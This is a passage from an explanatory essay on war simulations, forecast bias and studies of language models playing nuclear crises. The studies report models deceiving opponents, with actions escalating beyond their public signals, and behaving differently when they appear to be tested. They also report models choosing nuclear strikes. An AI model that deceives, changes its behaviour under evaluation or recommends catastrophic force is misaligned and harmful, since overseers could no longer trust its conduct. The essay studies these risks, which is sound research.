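where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the average plan has a 50 per cent chance and one plan scores 80. If the true chances and the errors both have standard deviations of 10 points, the fraction is 100 / (100 + 100), or a half, and the corrected estimate is 65 per cent. If the true chances vary by only 5 points, the fraction is 25 / (25 + 100), or a fifth, and the estimate falls to 56. In the illustration with 10,000 equal plans, the true chances don't vary at all, so every score should shrink to 50.

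Ben-Haim points out that these figures are hard to find. An oil company can look up how its earlier wells turned out, but Arden has never invaded Tern Island, so it has no such record. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that this kind of analysis is sensitive to the starting assumption, arguably more so when somebody has already selected the best result. A planner who wants war can assume that the average plan has a 65 per cent chance of success, and the correction will then do little to discourage an attack.

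Ben-Haim's alternative is to choose the plan that can tolerate the largest error, relative to its typical error, and still reach an acceptable result. Suppose Arden needs at least 40 per cent. One plan scores 60 per cent with a typical error of 20 points, and another scores 50 with a typical error of 5. The first plan fails if its score is too high by more than one typical error, while the second can be off by two. The second plan is therefore safer, although any search that ranks plans by score would put it lower.

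Errors that affect every plan in the same direction are harder to deal with. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, and the option with the higher estimate is chosen. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate has a 75 per cent chance of being too high. If both estimates always have the same error, the chance is only 50 per cent. Shared errors therefore weaken the optimiser's curse, but when a shared error favours attack, it makes every plan look better than it is.

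Running the simulation more times cannot reveal a wrong assumption. If Brask needs two hours to disperse its fighters and the simulation always assumes it needs twelve, every run contains the same mistake. After 200 runs, the margin of error around Arden's 60 per cent estimate is about 7 points either way. After a million runs it is about 0.1 points, but the estimate may be just as wrong. Shrinking the estimate towards the average score doesn't help either, because the average contains the same mistake. Arden needs evidence from outside the simulation, such as records of how long Brask's squadrons took to disperse in past exercises.

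### How well have combat models predicted wars?

The best outside evidence would be a systematic public record comparing forecasts with real wars, but none exists. The best-known cases mix computer models with expert judgement.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, estimated that the United States would suffer 45,000 casualties, including 10,000 dead. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a computer model and got a range of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 casualties. The actual toll was about 150 Americans killed in battle and fewer than 500 wounded. The Center's estimate was about seventy times too high, and even the bottom of Epstein's range was about five times too high. Mearsheimer, who did not rely on a large simulation, predicted a quick victory with fewer than 1,000 American casualties.

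These errors made attacking look less attractive, so combat models don't always favour the attacker. In 1991, anyone who believed the worst estimates had a reason to stay out of the war, but the United States fought anyway. The lopsided result might also have led planners to distrust the next pessimistic forecast.

In 2022, by contrast, forecasts underestimated how hard it would be for Russia to defeat Ukraine. According to press reports that February, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, with 4,000 Russian and 15,000 Ukrainian military deaths. Russian forces never took the city and left the surrounding region after about five weeks. By 2025 researchers had confirmed the names of more than 100,000 Russian military dead, though the war had lasted far longer than the one Milley described.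 Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, notes that Russian experts also expected a quick victory. Nobody has published the calculations behind Milley's figures, so outsiders can't tell whether a combat model produced them or which assumption was wrong.

Published checks on forecasts of the 2026 war with Iran cover what American officials and analysts expected, but none covers a combat model. The clearest correct forecast came from wargames played by people. In *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, former officials recall years of games in which Iran responded to a major American attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran halted shipping there within days of the war's start.

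The planners were wrong about how Iran would close the strait. They expected it to lay hundreds of mines, which would also have stopped its own tankers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called closure "economic suicide". Iran mostly used missiles and drones instead, so it could threaten other countries' ships and let its own through. In June 2025 Admiral Brad Cooper, who later took over US Central Command, told the Senate that the military could deal with a closure in "weeks and months", but Iran still controlled the strait three months into the war.

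Ewers and Tabatabai, in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, compared a wider set of assumptions with events. Analysts correctly expected the regime to survive the killing of its leaders, but they were wrong to expect large attacks by Iran's allied militias. They also expected Iran to be selective about which Gulf states it hit, but it attacked all six on the first day.

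The results also fell short of the administration's aims, which included destroying Iran's missiles. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites press reports of classified assessments that Iran kept about 70 per cent of its missile stockpile and mobile launchers. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) adds that the war did not make Iran give up its main demands, such as enriching uranium on its own soil. But missing an aim doesn't show that a forecast was wrong, and the administration has published neither the estimates it used nor the reported simulations with Claude.

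The outcome of a single war can show that an estimate of 10,000 deaths was far too high, but not that a 60 per cent chance of victory was wrong, because an attacker with that chance still loses four times in ten. To test percentages, an analyst needs to record many forecasts in advance and check whether events given a 60 per cent chance happened about 60 per cent of the time. Governments fight too few wars for that, but they could do it for smaller events, such as how many aircraft a base launches in an exercise or how many missiles get past a ship's defences. Accurate forecasts of these would make a campaign model more credible, but they wouldn't prove that it can predict how a government will respond.

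A simulation doesn't have to be very good to improve on human judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partners, and finds the officials overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, so even a simulation that only reminded users how often they were wrong could help.

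The political scientist Stephen Van Evera found at least some false optimism before every major war since 1740 (quoted by the Singapore research school RSIS, 2023). His finding leaves out crises in which an accurate or gloomy estimate persuaded a government not to fight, and these are the cases that would show simulation preventing war.

The Iran case also shows that a good warning may have no effect. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, told the New York Times that the closure could not have surprised the president. The White House says it had prepared for the closure. Other possible explanations in the report are that Trump expected Iran's government to fall first, and that he expected allies to help reopen the strait. A leader who hears several forecasts and acts on the most hopeful one is subject to the optimiser's curse, even if no computer is involved.

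Organisations can also discard a warning during the game. The United States spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a 2002 wargame against an Iran-like power, but had decided beforehand that America would win, according to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*. The retired Marine general Paul Van Riper used missiles and small boats to sink much of the American fleet. The controllers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

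### What people do with a secret advantage

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied how people behave once they believe they can disarm a rival, which forecasting records don't show. Between 2018 and 2020, they ran the study with 580 players in 115 teams, including naval officers, nuclear specialists, technology workers and students. Most players described themselves as senior professionals, and 71 per cent were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour over a disputed region.

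The experiment randomly assigned each team a cyber exploit, a vulnerability to one, both or neither. The exploit was secret access to the rival's nuclear command network that could stop the rival from launching. Vulnerable teams learned that the rival had the same access to their network. According to the briefing, the attack had a high probability of success, but nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last.

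The teams faced two crises. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized the region. In the second, which 97 teams played, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear attack. The teams chose from sixteen actions and explained their plans in writing.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 21 per cent of teams with only the exploit used them, as did 11 per cent of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability. No team without the exploit did. Only about eight teams used nuclear weapons in all, but if the exploit made no difference, the probability that all eight would be teams that had it is about 1 in 270.

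Far more teams attacked the command network. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30 per cent of teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams described a campaign to disable the rival's nuclear forces, and 39 of them relied on the cyberattack. Of those 39, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes on nuclear weapons.

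Vulnerability mostly made teams less ready to strike first, although a simple F/S calculation predicts that a state with more to lose by waiting will be readier to do so. Teams with only the vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, and many of their players said it made them more cautious, partly because they doubted their own weapons would work. But some of the teams that feared losing control took a different risk by letting junior commanders or automatic systems retaliate.

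Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own weapon was more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. They point out that the briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical language, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. This suggests overconfidence, but a player who reads that an attack will probably work isn't obviously overconfident for believing it. The teams that invented an exploit are better evidence, since nothing in their briefing supported it.

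The experiment used no AI and no combat simulation. Each team made one set of decisions per crisis, without a live opponent or any consequences, and the exploit was deliberately more powerful than a real one would probably be. But the briefing resembled the summary of a favourable simulation, because it gave leaders a short statement that a disarming attack would probably succeed and no way to check it. A closer test would give every team the same attack plan and vary the stated chance of success, the number of plans the computer had searched and the warnings about its assumptions.

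### False confidence or a useful warning?

Renic, who teaches military ethics, expects AI to make governments too confident about success in war. He starts with the rule in just war theory that a state should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. AI seems well suited to estimating that prospect, and Renic accepts part of the case for using it. People have misjudged wars throughout history, and an AI system could analyse more data without the influence of group pressure or a desire for revenge.

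He objects that a percentage can look complete while leaving out much of what decides a war. A computer can count tanks and money more easily than morale, determination or luck. During the Vietnam War, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy deaths and underestimated how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. "Success" also has no fixed meaning. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea or surviving as an independent state, and the chances of each are very different.

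Renic argues that an advanced AI system in 2011 would have correctly forecast a quick NATO victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. The country then fell apart. Leaders could have trusted the accurate military forecast and neglected the political consequences. A search program that stops counting when Tern Island is captured also leaves out what happens afterward.

Renic also worries about action bias, the tendency to do something when waiting would be better. Football goalkeepers, for example, tend to dive for penalties when standing still might work better. A system that lists attack plans could encourage this bias if the list leaves out "do nothing".

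Renic's argument is philosophical, and his historical examples involve people using statistics or ordinary judgement. He doesn't show that leaders with AI advice become more confident than leaders without it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives some evidence that a promised advantage encourages attack, but its players trusted a briefing rather than a machine.

The reply to Renic is that running a simulation many times can expose a fragile plan. Chretien ran his supply game 1,000 times and found the errors and absurd results more valuable than the final win rates. He did not claim to predict a real war. Repetition gave him more chances to notice stalemates and senseless decisions, and to find the rule that caused them.

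The same method could discourage Arden. Suppose its top plan succeeds 60 per cent of the time if Brask needs twelve hours to disperse its fighters, 35 per cent if it needs six, and 10 per cent if it needs two. If Arden's analysts think the three times equally likely, the plan's overall chance of success is 35 per cent, below the 40 per cent at which an attack becomes worthwhile. But they will find this only if they vary the dispersal time. If they fix it at twelve hours and vary only the weather and the accuracy of each missile, the simulation will keep returning 60 per cent.

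Whether repeated simulation produces caution or false confidence therefore depends partly on who chooses what to vary. If the team that wrote the plan also chooses the tests, it may never question the assumption that makes the plan work. A separate team could look for assumptions that make the plan fail, and could run a second search program for Brask with as many attempts as Arden's had. If the plan still wins against an opponent that has adapted to it, the weakness it exploits is more likely to be real. The later checks in DARPA's SCEPTER programme are a step in this direction, although simulators that rely on the same intelligence can repeat its mistakes.

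Staff also need to check favourable results as carefully as unfavourable ones. Suppose a simulation contains ten errors that help Arden and ten that hurt it. If staff search for bugs only when a result disappoints them, they might fix eight of the errors that hurt Arden and only two of those that help. The simulation would then have fewer errors but a strong bias towards attack. Chretien's method worked because he was trying to find faults in his own model and wasn't arguing for a war.

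When a government runs its simulations may matter too. *The Rubicon Theory of War*, an article in *International Security*, draws on a psychological model to argue that fear in peacetime often gives way to overconfidence on the eve of war because people become prone to different biases once they have made a decision. If that is right, a government that orders simulations while it is still comparing war with a settlement is more likely to take a bad result seriously. Once it has chosen war, it may use the simulations to look for a plan that scores well enough.

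## What do AI players do in simulated nuclear crises?

Arden's planners could test their attack plan against a language model playing Brask's president, but the test's value depends on how well the model imitates a real president. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of nuclear-armed states in many simulated crises. The models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game in some of these experiments and hardly ever in others.

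Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight AI agents each played a country with its own identity and history, and the simulation began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models the team tried were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one trained without human feedback, a process in which people rate a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. In a policy brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the researchers stress that the escalation was hard to predict.

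In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options available. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. Both experiments used models from about the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about the models that armed forces would use now.

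### Payne's tournament

Payne's tournament of February 2026 is more recent and far more detailed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns in all. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. One side led a state with advanced weapons and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other led a state with 347 warheads and a much larger army. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

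In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. They chose from 30 actions, described to them only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each action also had a numerical value hidden from the models, such as 80 for a full conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

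Payne measured deception by comparing each player's signals with its actions. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which gave opponents a reason to trust it. But when its actions had values between 200 and 500, they went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. In one game it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, then threatened to destroy the enemy's cities.

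In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side crossed the line that Payne uses for tactical nuclear use, a value of 450. The models differed in how often they crossed it and how much further they went:

| Model | Reached 450 (tactical use) | Reached 850 (threat to destroy cities) | Reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
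| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of only 14 appearances (a model that plays itself appears twice), so Gemini's 7 per cent is a single case. The first column may also overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Two of the options above 450 are threats against cities, so a model could cross that line without firing anything. Payne counts three times when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

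Threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents stepped down after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and after 18 per cent of actions of 450 or more (14 per cent in a separate count in the paper's appendix). No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

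The rules partly explain this. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore gave the opponent territory, and it earned nothing in return because the game had no treaties, trade or reward for avoiding a war.

The same rule removes much of what restrains real nuclear powers. If an attack takes one side's lead to five points, the game ends before the other side can retaliate, so its surviving submarines are useless. In Ellsberg's model, the rule lowers F, the loss from striking first, even though the briefings describe two states with large nuclear arsenals.

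### Deadlines and the first-strike scenario

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew from the start. Half of those twelve ended in a knockout well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline, while Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of the six with a deadline.

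In one scenario, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. In its reasoning, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that it had no later turn in which to recover and would otherwise certainly lose. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, each leader was told that defeat would mean the overthrow of the government and prison or execution for its leaders, and that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. A cleaner test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

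In the scenario closest to a first strike, the players were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack and might launch within hours. They were also told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant facing annihilation. In Ellsberg's terms, the chance of enemy attack was high, the loss from striking first was small and the loss from waiting was enormous, so a model that believed the briefing had every reason to strike.

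Gemini acted on the warning on turn 4, when it chose all-out nuclear war against GPT-5.2. In its game against Gemini, Claude instead reasoned that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. Claude opened by pulling its forces back, then escalated step by step and won. The difference came from how far each model accepted the briefing. An analyst who had run the scenario with only one of them could have concluded that such a warning leads straight to nuclear war or that a sensible leader would doubt it, depending on the model used.

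Gemini's attack was the only time a model chose all-out nuclear war. The other two all-out wars resulted from a rule about accidents. Whenever a state took an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that state knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in another, and the program turned both into all-out war. The 14 per cent in the table therefore reflects the accident rule as well as GPT-5.2's choices, though its choice of tactical nuclear strikes was not restrained.

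Payne says 21 games are enough to show the main patterns but not to be statistically confident of every finding. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) also warns against extrapolating to the real world, because so many of the scenarios threatened the players with a first strike or annihilation. All three companies have since released newer models.

### Other games, other answers

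Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, the main contractor for Thunderforge, asked models single questions instead of having them play whole games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In the 76 about escalation, models had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The team put different countries in charge, added alarming sentences to some prompts and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers in all. The eight models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

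Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the combined rate of threats and use by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

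The answers were also unstable. When the team asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials asking the same question could therefore get different advice on whether to threaten nuclear war. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had already found similar inconsistency in answers that models wrote in their own words.

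Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of the prompt affects the model's advice. In the last of ten rounds of a contest over a mineral, the model advises a nuclear-armed state whose rival has no nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, the leadership expects to win, a launch wins immediately and retaliation is impossible. The model's side is losing badly in one version, level with its rival in another, and so far ahead in a third that it will win without a launch. Touchent ran every version 30 times in each of four languages with nine models: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2.

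In English, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max launched every time, even when they were winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when the sides were level and 40 per cent when it was ahead. In Japanese, these rates fell to 17 per cent and zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate when it was ahead fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese, but the models that nearly always launched in English nearly always launched in Japanese too.

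A further test with Sonnet showed that the language it reasons in affects the launch rate more than the language of the prompt. In the version where Sonnet's side is ahead, an English prompt led to a launch 93 per cent of the time when it told Sonnet to reason in English and 37 per cent when it told Sonnet to reason in Japanese. Sonnet's Japanese reasoning often mentioned a moral cost or millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. The launch rate is also sensitive to small changes in the prompt, since merely telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English had raised it from 40 to 93 per cent.

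Launching carries no penalty in this game, so a model that plays only for the score will always launch. The experiment measures how often a model holds back for reasons other than the score. It doesn't test deterrence, because the rival has no way to deter a launch.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report games with very little escalation. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their games, AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red was told to settle the dispute on its own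 terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The evidence is thin because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't name the models.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, which makes it possible to see how much the results depend on the test:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Play up to 40 turns | Reached 450 in 1 of 6 appearances |
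| Payne, deadline | Play with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move, with orders to win and no possible retaliation | Launched in all 90 runs |

The settings also differed in other ways, such as how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering. Even so, a fixed tendency to escalate can't explain rates that range from almost zero to 100 per cent.

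### Why do the models escalate?

One explanation is the models' training text, which Panda and Reddie say contains a great deal of writing on coercion and the logic of nuclear war and relatively little on how crises calm down. This may be because a crisis that leaders quietly defuse leaves far less writing behind than a war does. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 experiments and on *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, favours a similar explanation. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes her as saying "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", after the American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

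Touchent's results offer some support for this. The rules and scoring were the same in every language, but some models became much more restrained when they reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, so reasoning in Japanese draws on different associations. Nobody outside the AI companies can check this explanation against the training text.

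Training with human feedback may also affect how readily models escalate. In the 2024 experiment, the model without it escalated most. Payne suspects that such training made GPT-5.2 strongly reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. OpenAI has not published enough about its training to settle the question.

A different explanation is the rules of the game. A game that turns a crisis into territory and points may encourage any player to treat a nuclear weapon as one more way to score. Computers seem to have had a similar effect before language models existed, when training text can't have been the cause. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* cites a 2021 study by John Emery, which showed that computer-assisted wargames could produce more rational play but also more nuclear use.

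The objective players are given may also encourage nuclear use. League and Dawson saw nuclear use only after they told Red to get its way. Payne's players could win only by gaining territory, and Touchent told players they must win. Real leaders usually have several aims, such as keeping an island, staying in office and surviving. If a prompt states only the first, the model has no instructions on how much weight to give the others.

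Limiting players to a menu of moves could also push them towards force. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. On arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed cooperation with conditions, which a menu of only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" leaves out. But Payne's menu had eight kinds of concession that no model chose, so adding peaceful options isn't enough if the rules penalise them.

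League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate two of these causes, the menu of moves and the assigned goal. One fixed version of one model would play a few hundred games in one scenario. In half of them the model would choose from a menu, and in the other half it would describe its moves freely. Within each half, the game would set the model's goal in some runs and let the model choose its own in the others. If, for example, the rate of nuclear use was about 70 per cent whenever the game set the goal and 10 per cent otherwise, with or without a menu, the assigned goal would be the main cause. If the rate was 70 per cent in all four groups, the cause would lie in the model or in something the groups shared, such as the scoring.

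Separating those last two explanations would take more runs. Payne has published the tournament's code, so another team could replay it with a rule that rewards both sides for a settlement. If the models began to make concessions, the old rule had been suppressing them. To test the role of the training text, a developer could train two copies of a model on text that differed only in how many histories of peacefully resolved crises it included, and put both through the same game. That would cost much more than changing a prompt, which may be why the published evidence on training text is indirect.

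Existing results suggest that launch rates depend on both the model and the game. Touchent kept the game the same and changed the model, and launch rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent. GPT-5.2's launch rate varied over a similar range across different games.

### Data about models or about people?

Panda and Reddie object that games between AI models reveal nothing about human judgement, and finding the cause of the escalation would not answer that objection. League and Dawson agree that researchers can learn much more from such games about the models than about how people would fight a war. But they want to widen the definition of a wargame from the study of human thinking to the study of whoever makes the decisions, and they expect that people and AI will increasingly make them together. A state that knew which model its rival consulted could then use wargames to learn what advice the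 rival was likely to receive.

This is a good reason to study the models, provided the game resembles how officials would use them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* gives the example of a US command that feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. That task is closer to one of Jensen and colleagues' questions than to playing an imaginary president for 40 turns. An official would also read the answer, question it and perhaps ignore it, and none of these experiments includes that step.

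Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, sees wargames as a way to map the dangers AI could bring to nuclear decisions. He argues that people will probably keep the final say over the use of force, so it is important to find out where AI could influence them for the worse. A game can help with this without predicting how a real crisis would unfold. If a model recommends a first strike whenever a briefing says that time to act is running out, its users should know, even if no real briefing matches the one in the game.

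Payne thinks AI players could become a powerful tool for studying crises between people, if researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. League and Dawson see no simple way to do this for nuclear war, because two nuclear powers have never fought one. They suggest comparing the models with mathematically optimal play, human players and past crises.

One disadvantage of simulating past crises is that the models have been trained on accounts of them. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing history instead of responding to its situation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes WarAgent, a system in which language models replay conflicts such as the two world wars. If such a system produces a world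 war in 1914, the result may come from the models' analysis of the crisis or simply from training data about how it ended. League and Dawson propose changing the historical facts a little at a time to find the point at which a model stops reproducing the historical course of events.

League and Dawson list further ways in which AI players can mislead. They confidently invent facts, especially in long games, and struggle to remember what happened much earlier. Their answers depend on the wording of the prompt, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones. They may also respond to being tested. Several of Touchent's models refused to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. A model might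 therefore behave differently when advising a real staff than it does in a safety test or a board game.

Repeating a simulation doesn't correct these faults, just as it didn't correct the twelve hours that Arden's simulation allowed for dispersing Brask's fighters. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

### A biased Brask

A biased AI player can make a first strike more tempting by overstating the chance that the rival will attack. Under Arden's plan for destroying Brask's forces, Arden would lose 20 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so striking is the better choice if the chance of an attack by Brask is above 20 per cent. Suppose the true chance is 10 per cent, but Arden's analysts have a language model play Brask's president in 1,000 games and it attacks in 400 of them. The expected loss from waiting then appears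 to be 40 instead of 10, so Arden strikes, even though Brask would probably not have attacked.

A player that is too passive is dangerous in a different way. Suppose that a blockade would gain Arden 30 if Brask gave way and lose it 60 if Brask fought. If the simulated Brask gives way in 90 per cent of games, the blockade looks worth (0.9 × 30) − (0.1 × 60) = 21. If the real chance is 50 per cent, it is worth −15, and Arden could blunder into a war it didn't want. GPT-5.2 could produce either error, because it might play a timid Brask in an open-ended game and a reckless one if the analyst wrote a deadline into the scenario.

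Because Payne's models never made concessions, a simulation with similar players could also miss a peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose Arden has a 55 per cent chance of winning the fishing grounds in a war, and each side would lose 0.1 of the grounds' value by fighting. War is then worth 0.45 to Arden, and Brask would give up as much as 0.65 of the grounds to avoid it, so both would prefer any settlement that gives Arden between 0.45 and 0.65. But if the simulated Brask never gives up anything, Arden's cabinet will compare 0.45 from a war with nothing from talks.

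The failure of threats in Payne's games could also mislead a defender. If Brask's planners see simulated opponents ignore nuclear threats three times out of four, they may conclude that deterrence by punishment doesn't work. They could respond by dispersing their aircraft and hardening their bases, which would make Brask safer. But they could also decide that they can protect themselves only by destroying Arden's missiles first.

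Naming real countries adds another source of error. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when North Korea was making the decision and in 10 per cent when the United States was, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. A quarter of the answers for China, for instance, mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But the models may also be repeating stereotypes from their training text. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't separate the two, and an analyst who used such a model to estimate the chance of a North Korean attack couldn't tell how much of the estimate came from stereotypes.

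A model's forecasts can also be accurate on average and still miss the most important move. Payne's players predicted each other's actions every turn, and between half and two-thirds of their forecasts were close. But 6 to 11 per cent were far too low, by 200 points or more on the hidden scale. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. For a state worried about a surprise attack, these rare underestimates matter more than the average error.

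The problem gets worse if Arden's program tests thousands of plans against the same simulated president, because it will favour the plans that this president handles badly. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 largely by exploiting GPT-5.2's restraint, and a search program could find the same weakness without anyone noticing. The resulting plan would be well suited to defeating a language model, but not necessarily a human president. Arden could catch some of these plans by testing them against several companies' models, although models trained on much the same books about nuclear strategy may share the same weaknesses.

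## How could states misread each other when both rely on simulation?

Brask's analysts can be as wrong about Arden as Arden's simulations are about Brask. The political scientist Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) argues that leaders fit new information to what they already believe. They tend to see more planning and hostility in a rival's behaviour than there is, and are slow to notice how threatening they look themselves. Simulation doesn't remove these habits, because people choose the inputs and interpret the results.

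Governments that rely on simulation can misread each other in four main ways. The first is mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as they do. If Arden's generals would attack whenever they had a clear advantage, Arden's analysts may build a simulated Brask that does the same. Second, a government can mistake a rival's precautions for preparations to attack, as Arden might when Brask disperses its fighters. Third, it can misjudge how much the rival trusts its own simulations. Fourth, it can mistake an exercise for a real event, either because a rival's rehearsal looks like a real mobilisation or because simulated data gets into the government's own warning system.

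### A computer score for the danger of attack

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The main public description of how it worked is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government mostly declassified in 2015.

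VRYAN held about 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength. The Soviet planning agency supplied secret figures on the state budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves, and a KGB unit of about 200 people kept the data up to date. The model then scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB specialists thought that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, with a comfortable margin at 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

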